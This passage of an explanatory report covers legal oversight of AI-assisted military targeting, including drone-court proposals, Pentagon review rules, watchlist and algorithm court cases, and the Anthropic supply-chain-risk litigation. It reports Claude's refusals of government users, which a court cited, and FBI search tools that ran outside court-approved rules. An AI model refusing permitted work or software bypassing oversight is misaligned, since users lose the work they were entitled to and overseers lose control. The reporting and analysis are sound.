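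Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. Under a transition rule, existing orders stay in force until they run out (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). The court had approved new certifications in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). After that, they would generally need an order for each target. The intelligence chiefs have asked Congress to restore the law, and the dispute is mainly over whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected messages for Americans' communications. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to put the renewal into the annual defense bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

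In June, two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order authorising surveillance, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would test whether the president accepts that he needs the judges' approval at all.

### Proposals for a drone court

Proposals for a similar court for strikes drew the most attention in February 2013, when the Senate was considering John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, as head of the CIA. Senator Angus King suggested that a court like the surveillance court should approve the killing of an American citizen. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said it would look at such proposals. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary under Bush and Obama, thought that one judge or a panel of three could give the public confidence that the case against a citizen was compelling. The law professors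 Amos Guiora and Jeffrey Brand later developed a fuller proposal for an "Operational Security Court" that would examine the intelligence before a strike.

Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, wanted the tribunal inside the executive. Under his plan, lawyers would argue for and against a strike before the president's senior security advisers. The president could overrule them but would have to explain himself to Congress. The plan would give the target an advocate, which the surveillance court normally does not do, but it would fail every test of independence.

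Congress has not created a special court to approve strikes or a review board within the executive. In May 2013, President Obama said that such a court raised serious constitutional issues, and that a board might add bureaucracy without winning more public trust.

James Robertson, a retired judge who had served on the surveillance court, opposed the idea because the Constitution lets federal judges decide only actual cases and controversies, and he thought approving a planned strike would amount to giving advice. The law professor Stephen Vladeck refined this objection. He argued that courts tolerate one-sided warrants partly because somebody may contest the search later, for example at a trial, but a person killed in a strike cannot contest it.

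Appeals courts have accepted the surveillance court even though its targets rarely get a later hearing either, which weakens this objection. In 2025, the government told defendants in only six criminal proceedings that it planned to use evidence from such surveillance. But approving a killing would stretch the analogy with a warrant much further, and the Supreme Court might well reject that extension.

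Speed is a weaker objection than it sounds in the cases King had in mind. More than a year passed between the press reports that Anwar al-Aulaqi was on a target list and the strike that killed him. A judge could have reviewed the listing in that time without knowing when or where the strike would happen. In emergencies, the surveillance act lets the attorney general authorize surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. That works for a wiretap because the agency can stop listening and destroy the recordings if the judge refuses.

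Judges also have some relevant expertise. The surveillance court routinely decides questions close to whether a man works for al-Qaeda, and the Guantanamo judges decided that very question from secret files. Judges have much less experience deciding whether a strike would kill too many nearby civilians. A drone court could therefore check who a target is more competently than it could check how the military plans to kill him.

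The most serious objection is that the court would lend its authority to killings it could not properly examine. It would hear only the government's side, approve most requests, and make later review harder, because an officer with a judge's order would have a strong defense against any lawsuit. Requiring the court to appoint an outside adviser in every case to argue against the strike would help, but the adviser still could not get the target's account.

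Vladeck proposed a lawsuit after the strike instead. Congress would let the victims' families claim nominal damages, a token sum, because the purpose would be a ruling on whether the strike was lawful. The judge would hear a real dispute between two parties and would not have to decide in a hurry. Jameel Jaffer, then a lawyer at the ACLU, likewise preferred review by ordinary courts to a new tribunal. Both ideas would need a new statute to remove the limits on damages suits that ended the al-Aulaqi family's case. A lawsuit afterwards would also have been the only useful kind of review for the two Americans who died in these strikes without being specifically targeted, since no one would have put their names before a judge beforehand.

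### How much time would a judge have per target?

The 2013 proposals covered a small number of strikes. The government counted 473 counterterrorism strikes under Obama, or about one every five days, which eleven judges could have handled easily. In the Iran war, by contrast, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days.

Suppose a court the size of the surveillance court had to approve each target. The time available per target is the judges' total working minutes divided by the number of targets. The surveillance court normally has one judge on duty at a time while the others hear ordinary cases in their home courts, so the first row shows the time per target with one judge on duty.

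| Period | Who works | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| First day, 1,000 targets | One judge, 8 hours | 29 seconds |
| First day, 1,000 targets | All 11 judges, 8 hours | 5 minutes |
| First day, 1,000 targets | All 11 judges, 24 hours without a break | 16 minutes |
| 38 days, 13,000 targets | All 11 judges, 8 hours every day | 15 minutes |

At the first day's rate, the court would have received as many requests in about six hours as the surveillance court got in all of 2025. Giving each target one hour that day would have taken 125 judges. More judges would handle the volume, but each would still be reading a file prepared in a hurry.

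The calculation understates how feasible advance approval would be, because planners had drawn up many targets before the war. Eleven judges dividing up 1,000 folders and spending two hours on each would need about 23 working days, which is feasible in peacetime. The school in Minab was reportedly on a prewar target list. A judge who asked for the date of the latest image might have exposed the error, but one who only read the folder would have seen a building labeled as part of a naval base.

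Approving strikes in advance would be a strange job for a court. The court would have to approve a list of places to bomb in a country the United States was not at war with, and its approval could look like consent to the war. The list would also go out of date, since analysts add targets once the fighting starts and buildings change their use.

### Approving the targeting software

The yearly approval of rules under Section 702 suggests another way to handle the volume. A reviewing body, which need not be a court, would approve the AI system and the conditions for using it. For software that labels buildings in satellite images, the body would need to settle at least four things.

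Advance approval of a targeting system would start with rules for its data. The rules could bar analysts from nominating a building based on an old label unless they had checked a recent image, and could require that any note that a building is now a school be added to the main targeting database. They would also have to cover the developer's training data, because a model trained on desert bases may do badly in a dense city.

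Next, the body would set a limit on errors. A useful limit would apply to the share of approved targets that turn out to be wrong, in the kind of place where the military will use the software. Where weapons stores are rare, software that wrongly flags few other buildings can still produce mostly wrong labels. Suppose a city has 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are weapons stores, and the software flags 90% of the stores and 2% of the other buildings. It produces 90 correct labels and 198 wrong ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged buildings are civilian. If analysts then reject nine in ten of the wrong labels and keep all the correct ones, the approved targets still include about 20 civilian buildings along with the 90 stores.

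The approval would also define how the software may be used. The body might let it suggest vehicles as targets in open country but not buildings in a city, or let it rank targets that people have found but not nominate new ones. The approval should lapse when the developer changes the software substantially, even if the year is not over.

Finally, the body would specify the human checks. It could require an analyst to look at the original image rather than the software's summary, and to record a reason for accepting the label. To test these checks, inspectors could slip images of known civilian buildings into the queue and count how many the analysts catch.

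The Pentagon's buying rules do not yet produce all the records such a body would need. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a hypothetical AI project and an ordinary software project through the rules for planning a purchase. The core rules gave weak or no direction on governing training data, tracing which version of a model did what, deciding when to retrain a model, or detecting declines in its performance. Other documents filled some gaps, but project offices had to work out for themselves how the documents fit together.

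### What went wrong with the FBI's search tools

The surveillance court has already had trouble with software that bypassed its rules. FBI staff must record a reason and get approval before they search Section 702 data for an American's messages, and the Justice Department must audit those searches. In August 2024, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that ran such searches without the record, approval or audit. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), which argues for a warrant requirement, says the court's March 2025 opinion revealed this and that the department switched off the tool early that year.

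A year later, according to press reports that the Brennan Center cites, the court found that the FBI was using a similar tool and that the NSA and CIA also had such tools. The court ordered the agencies to re-engineer them, according to a New York Times report relayed by The American Prospect (2026). The opinion was still secret that spring, so outsiders could not tell how serious the violations were.

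The judges had approved the written rules for searches, but because of a software feature, some searches were not treated as searches under those rules. The same could happen with targeting. A rule that an analyst must check every "nominated" target achieves little if officers also pick targets from a ranked map that the program displays. Reviewers would have to examine the program and its logs as well as the manual. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* urged Congress to ask whether the surveillance court has received a full description of the AI systems that agencies use with Section 702 data.

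The court did learn about the tools, but it relied on officials in another department to report them. Justice Department staff review each NSA targeting decision under Section 702, and the government must report every violation it identifies to the court. The military has no comparable outside staff for strikes, and it has cut most of the specialists who came closest to filling that role. Without such a staff, a body that approved targeting rules once a year would know little about how officers applied them.

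### The checks the Pentagon already has

Governments already review new weapons themselves. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military has had rules for legal reviews of new weapons since the 1970s.

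Government lawyers conduct these reviews, usually before the armed forces adopt a weapon. The treaty does not require a state to disclose the results. The main question is whether the weapon can ever be used lawfully, so a guided missile passes even though an officer could fire it at a school. The test is poorly suited to software that suggests targets, because such software injures nobody by itself, and lawyers disagree about whether it counts as a "means or method" of warfare.

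The January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces receive them. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon's policy chief take part both times, joined by the research chief at the first stage and the acquisition chief at the second. They consider, among other things, whether testing shows that the weapon works under realistic conditions and whether it stays within its set area and time. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

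The directive exempts several kinds of system from senior review, including weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attack. Maven, the software used in 13,000 strikes, does not need senior review as an autonomous weapon because an officer approves each target. A single experimental drone might need that review.

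| | Article 36 review | Directive 3000.09 senior review | Programmatic review by an outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The state's own lawyers | Senior Pentagon officials | People the Pentagon cannot dismiss |
| Covers targeting software? | Disputed | Not if a person selects the targets | Yes |
| When | Before adoption | Before development and before fielding | Before use, then yearly and after major changes |
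| Looks at errors in actual use? | Not as a rule | Mainly relies on tests before use | Yes |

The reviewers in both internal checks know weapons, see secret test results and can stop a bad design before the military buys it, but they work for the department that wants the weapon.

The line between software that advises and a weapon that decides may soon move. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a new version of the military's targeting doctrine. It was approved in April 2026 without any announcement, and the latest public edition was still the one from 2018. The new doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

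A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report. A bill in Congress would also revise the policy, which is set out in a 2023 directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. Under the 2023 directive, a system that picks and attacks targets while a person watches, ready to intervene, counts as autonomous and normally needs senior review. If the Pentagon counted that person's watching as selecting the target, the same system could go into use without that review.

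## How have courts handled security decisions that involved AI or automated lists?

Judges rarely rule on strikes, but they often rule on security decisions that stop short of force, such as who may board a plane, whom the government may deport and whose software the military may buy. Some of these decisions came from a shared database or an algorithm. The resulting cases show what a judge can do about an error in such a system once a case gets past the early obstacles.

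### Watchlists

On January 2, 2005, Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, tried to fly from San Francisco to Malaysia with her 14-year-old daughter. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours because her name was on the No Fly List, the government's list of people who may not board commercial flights. She was allowed to leave the next day, but the State Department then revoked her visa, and she could not return to the United States. She sued in 2006.

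The government argued, among other things, that she could not claim constitutional rights because she was a foreigner abroad. An appeals court disagreed in 2012, because her years of study had given her a substantial connection with the United States. The case went to trial in December 2013, and Judge William Alsup found that an FBI agent had put her on the No Fly List by accident when he filled in a form in 2004. The form asked agents to tick the databases that a person should be kept out of, but he ticked the ones he wanted her in.

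The agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him under oath in 2013. By then the government had been defending the case for more than seven years and had invoked the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence. It conceded at trial that she was no threat. Officials had taken her off the No Fly List soon after the arrest, but the original entry had spread to other databases, and Alsup compared it to "a bad credit report that will never go away". He ordered the government to trace and correct every record that came from the form.

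No AI was involved, but the wrong entry spread much as the outdated label on the school in Minab reportedly did. The error came to light because the person who had made it could be questioned.

*Latif v. Holder* (2014) was about what the government must tell people on the No Fly List. Ayman Latif, a Marine veteran (not the Guantanamo prisoner of the same surname), and twelve other American citizens and permanent residents had learned at airports that they could not fly. When they complained, the government sent letters that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. Judge Anna Brown in Oregon held that this violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The government had to tell them whether they were listed, give them reasons as far as security allowed, and let them respond. That October, the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list.

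The victory helped the other claimants less. In 2015 the government adopted new procedures for citizens and permanent residents, which give a listed person an unclassified summary of the reasons when possible. The remaining claimants thought their summaries had too little detail to answer, but Brown accepted them, and so did an appeals court in 2019. In 2021 another appeals court ruled against 23 Americans who challenged the larger terrorism watchlist, from which the No Fly List is drawn. They had endured long searches and detentions at the border, but the judges did not think such delays took away a liberty that the Constitution protects.

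The government can also try to end a case by taking the plaintiff off the list. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, says that FBI agents told him during a business trip to Sudan that he was on the No Fly List, and that they offered to remove him if he informed on members of his mosque in Oregon. He refused, and sued in 2013. In 2016 the government removed his name and argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

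In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue. A defendant who stops doing something after being sued has to show that it cannot reasonably be expected to start again. The government had sworn that it would not put Fikre back on the No Fly List based on the information it currently had. Justice Gorsuch wrote that this did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque. Two justices added that the government need not disclose classified information to show that it won't relist someone.

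The rule would matter for target lists, since without it officials could end any lawsuit by quietly removing the claimant from the list. But a claimant benefits from the rule only after showing that he was on the list. Fikre could show this because the government had told him he was listed.

### Algorithms that screen passengers and search police files

European judges have gone further and ruled on the algorithms themselves. Under a 2016 European Union directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to national police units. Software compares the data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", patterns thought to indicate terrorism or serious crime. The Ligue des droits humains, a human rights group, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and the country's Constitutional Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the directive was valid.

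In June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight each one gets, without human intervention and review. One reason was that an officer has to check each match individually, and the check means little if nobody can tell why the program produced the match. The other was that if the reason for a match cannot be understood, the passenger may lose the right to an effective judicial remedy, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees.

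The judges also looked at the error rate. According to a European Commission document they cited, officers rejected at least five out of six of the automated matches they reviewed in 2018 and 2019. The same calculation applies to software that flags weapons stores in a city.

The ruling requires that a judge hearing a passenger's complaint be able to examine the criteria and how the program applies them. The passenger must also be able to examine them, unless state security is at risk. That is far more access than any American claimant has obtained over a strike. It is somewhat unclear how much AI the ruling forbids, because a model that engineers train once and then freeze does not change its own criteria. The concern about remedies would still apply to a frozen model that nobody can explain. The ruling has no direct effect on military targeting, because the EU treaties leave national security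 to the member states.

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police use software to link databases and search them for connections. Hesse was already using a platform from Palantir, the company that builds Maven, while Hamburg was not yet using such software. The court held that linking data intrudes on people's privacy more than collecting it did, because the software can produce new knowledge about people whom nobody suspects. It also held that police need stronger grounds the more freely they can search, and that both laws set the threshold too low. The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately and gave Hesse until the end of September to rewrite its own.

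The court said that legislators may allow self-learning systems only with special safeguards, because such systems could detach from their original programming and become hard to check. The claimants did not have to show that the software had ever flagged them. The court accepted that they could well be among those affected, because police files also contain witnesses, victims and people who reported a crime. In the United States, the Supreme Court's *Clapper* decision on surveillance would probably have stopped such a case at the start.

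### Visas and immigration raids in the United States

American judges have recently heard several cases in which AI was said to have helped the government decide whom to deport. The evidence of AI's role is much weaker than the publicity suggests.

In March 2025, press reports described a State Department program called "Catch and Revoke", which would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for support of Hamas. University professors' groups sued over the arrests and visa revocations that followed. After a trial in Boston that July, Judge William Young ruled on September 30 that officials had unlawfully targeted noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech. The most detailed evidence concerned the work of human analysts. A senior Homeland Security official testified that a team of them had worked through a list of more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymously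 run website that publishes profiles of activists, and had written reports on a few, which went to the State Department. Young's ruling rests on what officials did and why, so it would stand even if no AI had been used. Three labor unions filed a separate suit in October 2025 that directly challenges the AI-assisted monitoring.

The court record is clearer about a simpler kind of automation. In spring 2025 the immigration authorities terminated the records of thousands of foreign students in the database that schools use to track their legal status. At a hearing in Washington that April, officials told Judge Ana Reyes that they had chosen the students by running about 1.3 million names through an FBI crime database. This produced some 6,400 matches, which a small team passed on with little individual review. One match was Akshar Patel, a student in Texas whose reckless driving charge had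 been dismissed. By then judges around the country had ruled for students, and the government restored the records. The name-matching needed no AI, but a person approved each result without really examining it, which is the weakness that critics fear in targeting.

In two cases about immigration raids, evidence from the agents themselves established that they had used AI. In an Oregon case about warrantless arrests, an officer testified that a facial recognition app had returned two different names for the same handcuffed woman. Testimony also described a Palantir-built app that maps where people whom agents may want to arrest are likely to live. In a Chicago case about agents' use of force against protesters and journalists, Judge Sara Ellis noted in November 2025 that body-camera video showed an agent giving ChatGPT a short description and some pictures and asking it to write his report.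 She thought this might help explain why the reports did not match the videos. An appeals court had already put her order restricting the agents on hold as too broad.

The Chicago footnote is minor, but it concerns a use-of-force report, the kind of document any later review depends on. Without the video, Ellis would have had only an account written by an AI that had not seen the events.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

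The most thoroughly litigated dispute about military AI so far concerns who may sell it. Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven, and the Pentagon used it under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to the Pentagon's request.

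After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on February 27, the day before the attack on Iran, to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a "supply-chain risk" and that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation came on March 3, under two statutes. On March 9, Anthropic filed two lawsuits, because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

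| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Which court | Trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside, August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 2026 |

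In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26, seventeen days after Anthropic sued. Her injunction returned matters to where they stood on February 27. It let the Pentagon stop using Claude and switch to another supplier, provided it did so lawfully.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on April 8, refusing in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to suspend the other designation while the case was pending. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, but they thought this harm was mainly financial. They considered it much worse for a court to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". They expressed no view on who was right and sped up the case. Anthropic could not enter new defense contracts but could keep working for other agencies, according to Axios' *Government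 doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

Lin issued her final ruling on August 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had violated due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Section 3252 did not apply to the company, because the statute is about covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it relied on one from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with the company.

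But Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had no power to order agencies to stop using its products, because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

Much of the ruling concerns Michael's warning, in a four-page memo, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted sworn evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, that an installed model does not change, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it. The government offered nothing to contradict this, dropped the point, and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so there had been time to hear from the company first.

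A court thus tested and rejected an official claim about a military AI system. It needed no classified evidence because the government had filed its whole record of the decision publicly.

The D.C. Circuit had asked both sides to brief the same question, but drew a different conclusion from the answers and upheld the designation under section 4713 on September 25. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's summary, the majority, Judges Katsas and Rao, found it sufficient that Anthropic trains Claude and could supply updates. They reasoned that the company had "manipulated" the product in the statute's sense by building in restrictions, whatever its motive. They also pointed to Claude's refusals of requests from government users. Lin had treated the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a problem with the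 ordinary commercial version, which Anthropic had promptly helped to fix.

Judge Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the preceding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government call any contractor a security threat for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* similarly argues that ordinary software firms might count as risks just because they can send out updates or cut off customers who do not pay.

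The change from "an adversary" to "any person" helps the majority, because it shows that Congress wanted section 4713 to cover suppliers who are not enemies. It is weaker evidence of what those suppliers must do to count as a risk, and Henderson's reading of that requirement seems at least as natural as the majority's.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. A week later, seventeen former security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion first and found the reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed rehearing on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed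 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's injunction still protects Anthropic against the section 3252 designation and the wider bans.

### How much should judges defer?

The government argues that courts should defer to it because a supply-chain risk is a prediction. Nobody can prove in advance that a supplier will cause trouble, and the people who run military systems are better placed than judges to estimate the risk. AI makes prediction harder because even a model's maker cannot fully say what it will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Katsas later wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry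 that a critical defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). If that happened, soldiers could die, and judges would not be held accountable.

Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes a more moderate version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

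Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) opens by accepting that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors. Anthropic objected that ending a contract would have dealt with the risk, and that the label and the bans went much further. Lin reasoned similarly. She found the alleged danger hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own conduct, since Hegseth had threatened a few days earlier to compel the company to supply Claude as essential to national security, and Michael wrote to Anthropic the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. When she asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, he would not answer yes or no.

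Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* proposes a general rule for when judges should defer to the government on security. It starts from two Supreme Court cases. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld a ban on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries after asking little more than whether the policy was plausibly related to security. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it rejected the government's reason for adding a question to the census because the reason seemed contrived. Under the proposed rule, judges would defer to operational judgments, such as whether to use Claude in a classified system. They would review more closely when the government uses a security power to impose a penalty, checking whether the penalty fits the stated risk and whether the record supports it. The article also responds to an objection Justice Thomas raised in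 the census case, that opponents can always accuse an official of bad faith. It argues that judges would compare documents without having to guess at officials' motives.

The proposal works well for contractors, law firms and critics with security clearances. It would do less for people on target lists, because it would give the most deference to strikes, the clearest example of an operational judgment.

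Deference also explains only part of the split between the two courts. Each court interpreted its statute independently, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive. The majority deferred mainly on whether the Pentagon had a milder option, letting Hegseth choose a "clean break" over a review of each system that used Claude. The harder conflict is over speech, where the courts interpreted nearly the same events in opposite ways.

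The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The timing partly supports this, since Hegseth made his threat on February 24 and tied it to the term, two days before the company's chief executive publicly refused. The majority also noted that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without any reprisal. Lin's best evidence is Michael's memo, which says that the risk grew because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That sentence strongly suggests that the press played some part. Lin was also reviewing the president's and Hegseth's posts, which are full of insults, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the formal designation under section 4713.

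### Why these claimants got a hearing

Anthropic obtained an injunction seventeen days after it sued. The families in *Burnley* sued six weeks before Anthropic did, over a strike that killed their relatives, and are still waiting for a court in Trinidad to declare the men dead.

The most important difference between these cases is whether the claimant had notice of the decision. Anthropic read about the measures in two social media posts and then got a letter. Travelers on the No Fly List find out at the check-in desk. Bilal Abdul Kareem, the journalist in Syria, could only infer from near misses that he was on a list. Someone who has been told about a decision can prove the injury that standing requires. In *Latif* the courts made the government tell people whether they were listed, but they could do so because the claimants had already been turned away at airports.

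The claimants were also identifiable, since watchlist entries and designations have names attached. A strike, however, may hit people whose names the attacker never knew, like the men under the palm tree in Khashamir, and sometimes nobody confirms afterwards who died.

Plaintiffs could challenge these decisions from outside the United States. Ibrahim won her case from Malaysia, and Fikre was in Sweden when he sued. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, should have had notice and a chance to respond before the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company, although the court left the label in place in the meantime. All three had rights under American law because of citizenship, years of study, or business in the country, ties that most people living near a target in Yemen or Iran lack.

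How much those ties help a claimant depends on the law that covers the decision. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people harmed by a federal agency's decision ask a court to set it aside, and the judge examines the reasons and evidence the agency had at the time. A thin file counts against the agency. Lin called the Pentagon's record "slim", and the Pentagon lost. The Dutch judges did something similar over the farmhouse in Chora, and American judges routinely review pollution permits and drug approvals this way. The act required the government to justify its refusal to buy Claude, but it has an exception for wartime operations in the field, so it probably would not require the government to justify a strike on a target that Maven had recommended with Claude's help.

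The European cases avoided the problem of notice because a Belgian association and a group of German claimants could challenge the rules for screening software without showing that it had singled anyone out. Israel's Supreme Court let human rights groups challenge targeted killing in the same way. American courts generally do not allow this, so a flaw in a program that affects everyone slightly is hard to challenge until it has badly harmed someone who can prove it.

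## What does AI change for a reviewer who gets access?

Anthropic, the travelers on the No Fly List and the Belgian human rights group all got judges to examine how a government had reached a decision. Suppose that a judge or an inspector also takes up the case of the widow of the man who lived next to the warehouse, and that the military hands over the target folder and the software's records. The reviewer will want to know what the officers knew, who decided, on what grounds, and what precautions they took. The software makes some of these questions harder to answer and others easier.

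### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, thinks that AI puts one black box, a system whose output people can see but whose workings they cannot, inside another. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security article previewing her 2025 book of the same name, she describes national security decisions as the outer box, because officials classify them, Congress has few expert staff to follow them and courts mostly defer to the executive. The inner box is the AI model, because users and even programmers generally cannot tell why it produced a given recommendation.

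Deeks expects the combination of AI and secrecy to worsen existing oversight problems. A reviewer who already struggles to learn whether an operation was lawful must also learn whether a particular AI program complied with the law and decide who answers for its errors. Secrecy keeps outsiders from understanding what insiders understand, and with AI, even the insiders may not fully understand the decision.

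In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) accepts this diagnosis. She writes that others had made the general point before, but that Deeks adds useful detail about how the problem arises in practice. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know that AI helped to produce an intelligence report, and so may not know which failures to investigate.

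Patel doubts Deeks's remedies more than her account of the problem. Deeks wants Congress to require reports on high-risk AI, as it does for covert action. Patel objects that such reporting depends on separate, identifiable actions, while a battlefield system may run around the clock, and somebody would have to decide which of its outputs to report. Deeks also expects the surveillance court to demand a model's training data and error rates. Patel thinks it might not unless Congress told it to. The search tools that the FBI ran outside the court's rules support Patel's view, because the judges learned of them only when the Justice Department reported them.

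The metaphor combines two problems that need different solutions. A court order or a security clearance can get a reviewer past secrecy, but neither makes a model less opaque. How much that opacity matters depends on what the reviewer is trying to find out.

### What did the officers know?

Software should make it easier for a reviewer to reconstruct how a decision was made. When officers talk through a target, the reviewer later has to rely on their memories, which may be self-serving. A program can record who was logged in, which images they opened, which alerts appeared and when each person clicked.

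Detailed records can still be wrong. On April 1, 2018, an American drone in Somalia destroyed a pickup truck, killing 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. According to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), the task force had noted each time an "adult male" got in or out, but mistook the woman and child for one man. A military investigation found that everyone had followed standard procedures. Software might have recorded the same mistake, with more precise timestamps.

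A reviewer also needs to know whether anybody used AI at all, and the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi suggests that the military may be unable to say. On the night of February 2, 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, later told Bloomberg that Project Maven's computer vision had helped find targets. One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was a few meters away. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a repost of The Independent's report, says that the military accepted in late 2024 that two civilians had "more likely than not" died.

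According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), when journalists asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. The family had received a letter of condolence that did not explain what had happened, and says it got no compensation from the United States.

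The two replies can both be true. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and says none examined the technology used to choose the target. If investigators never ask about software, their files won't show whether it was used. Perhaps logs from that night exist on another system and the spokesperson did not check it. Officials have acknowledged using AI in that night's strikes generally, and they have acknowledged al-Rawi's death, but they have never connected the two. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* therefore goes a little too far in calling him the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting.

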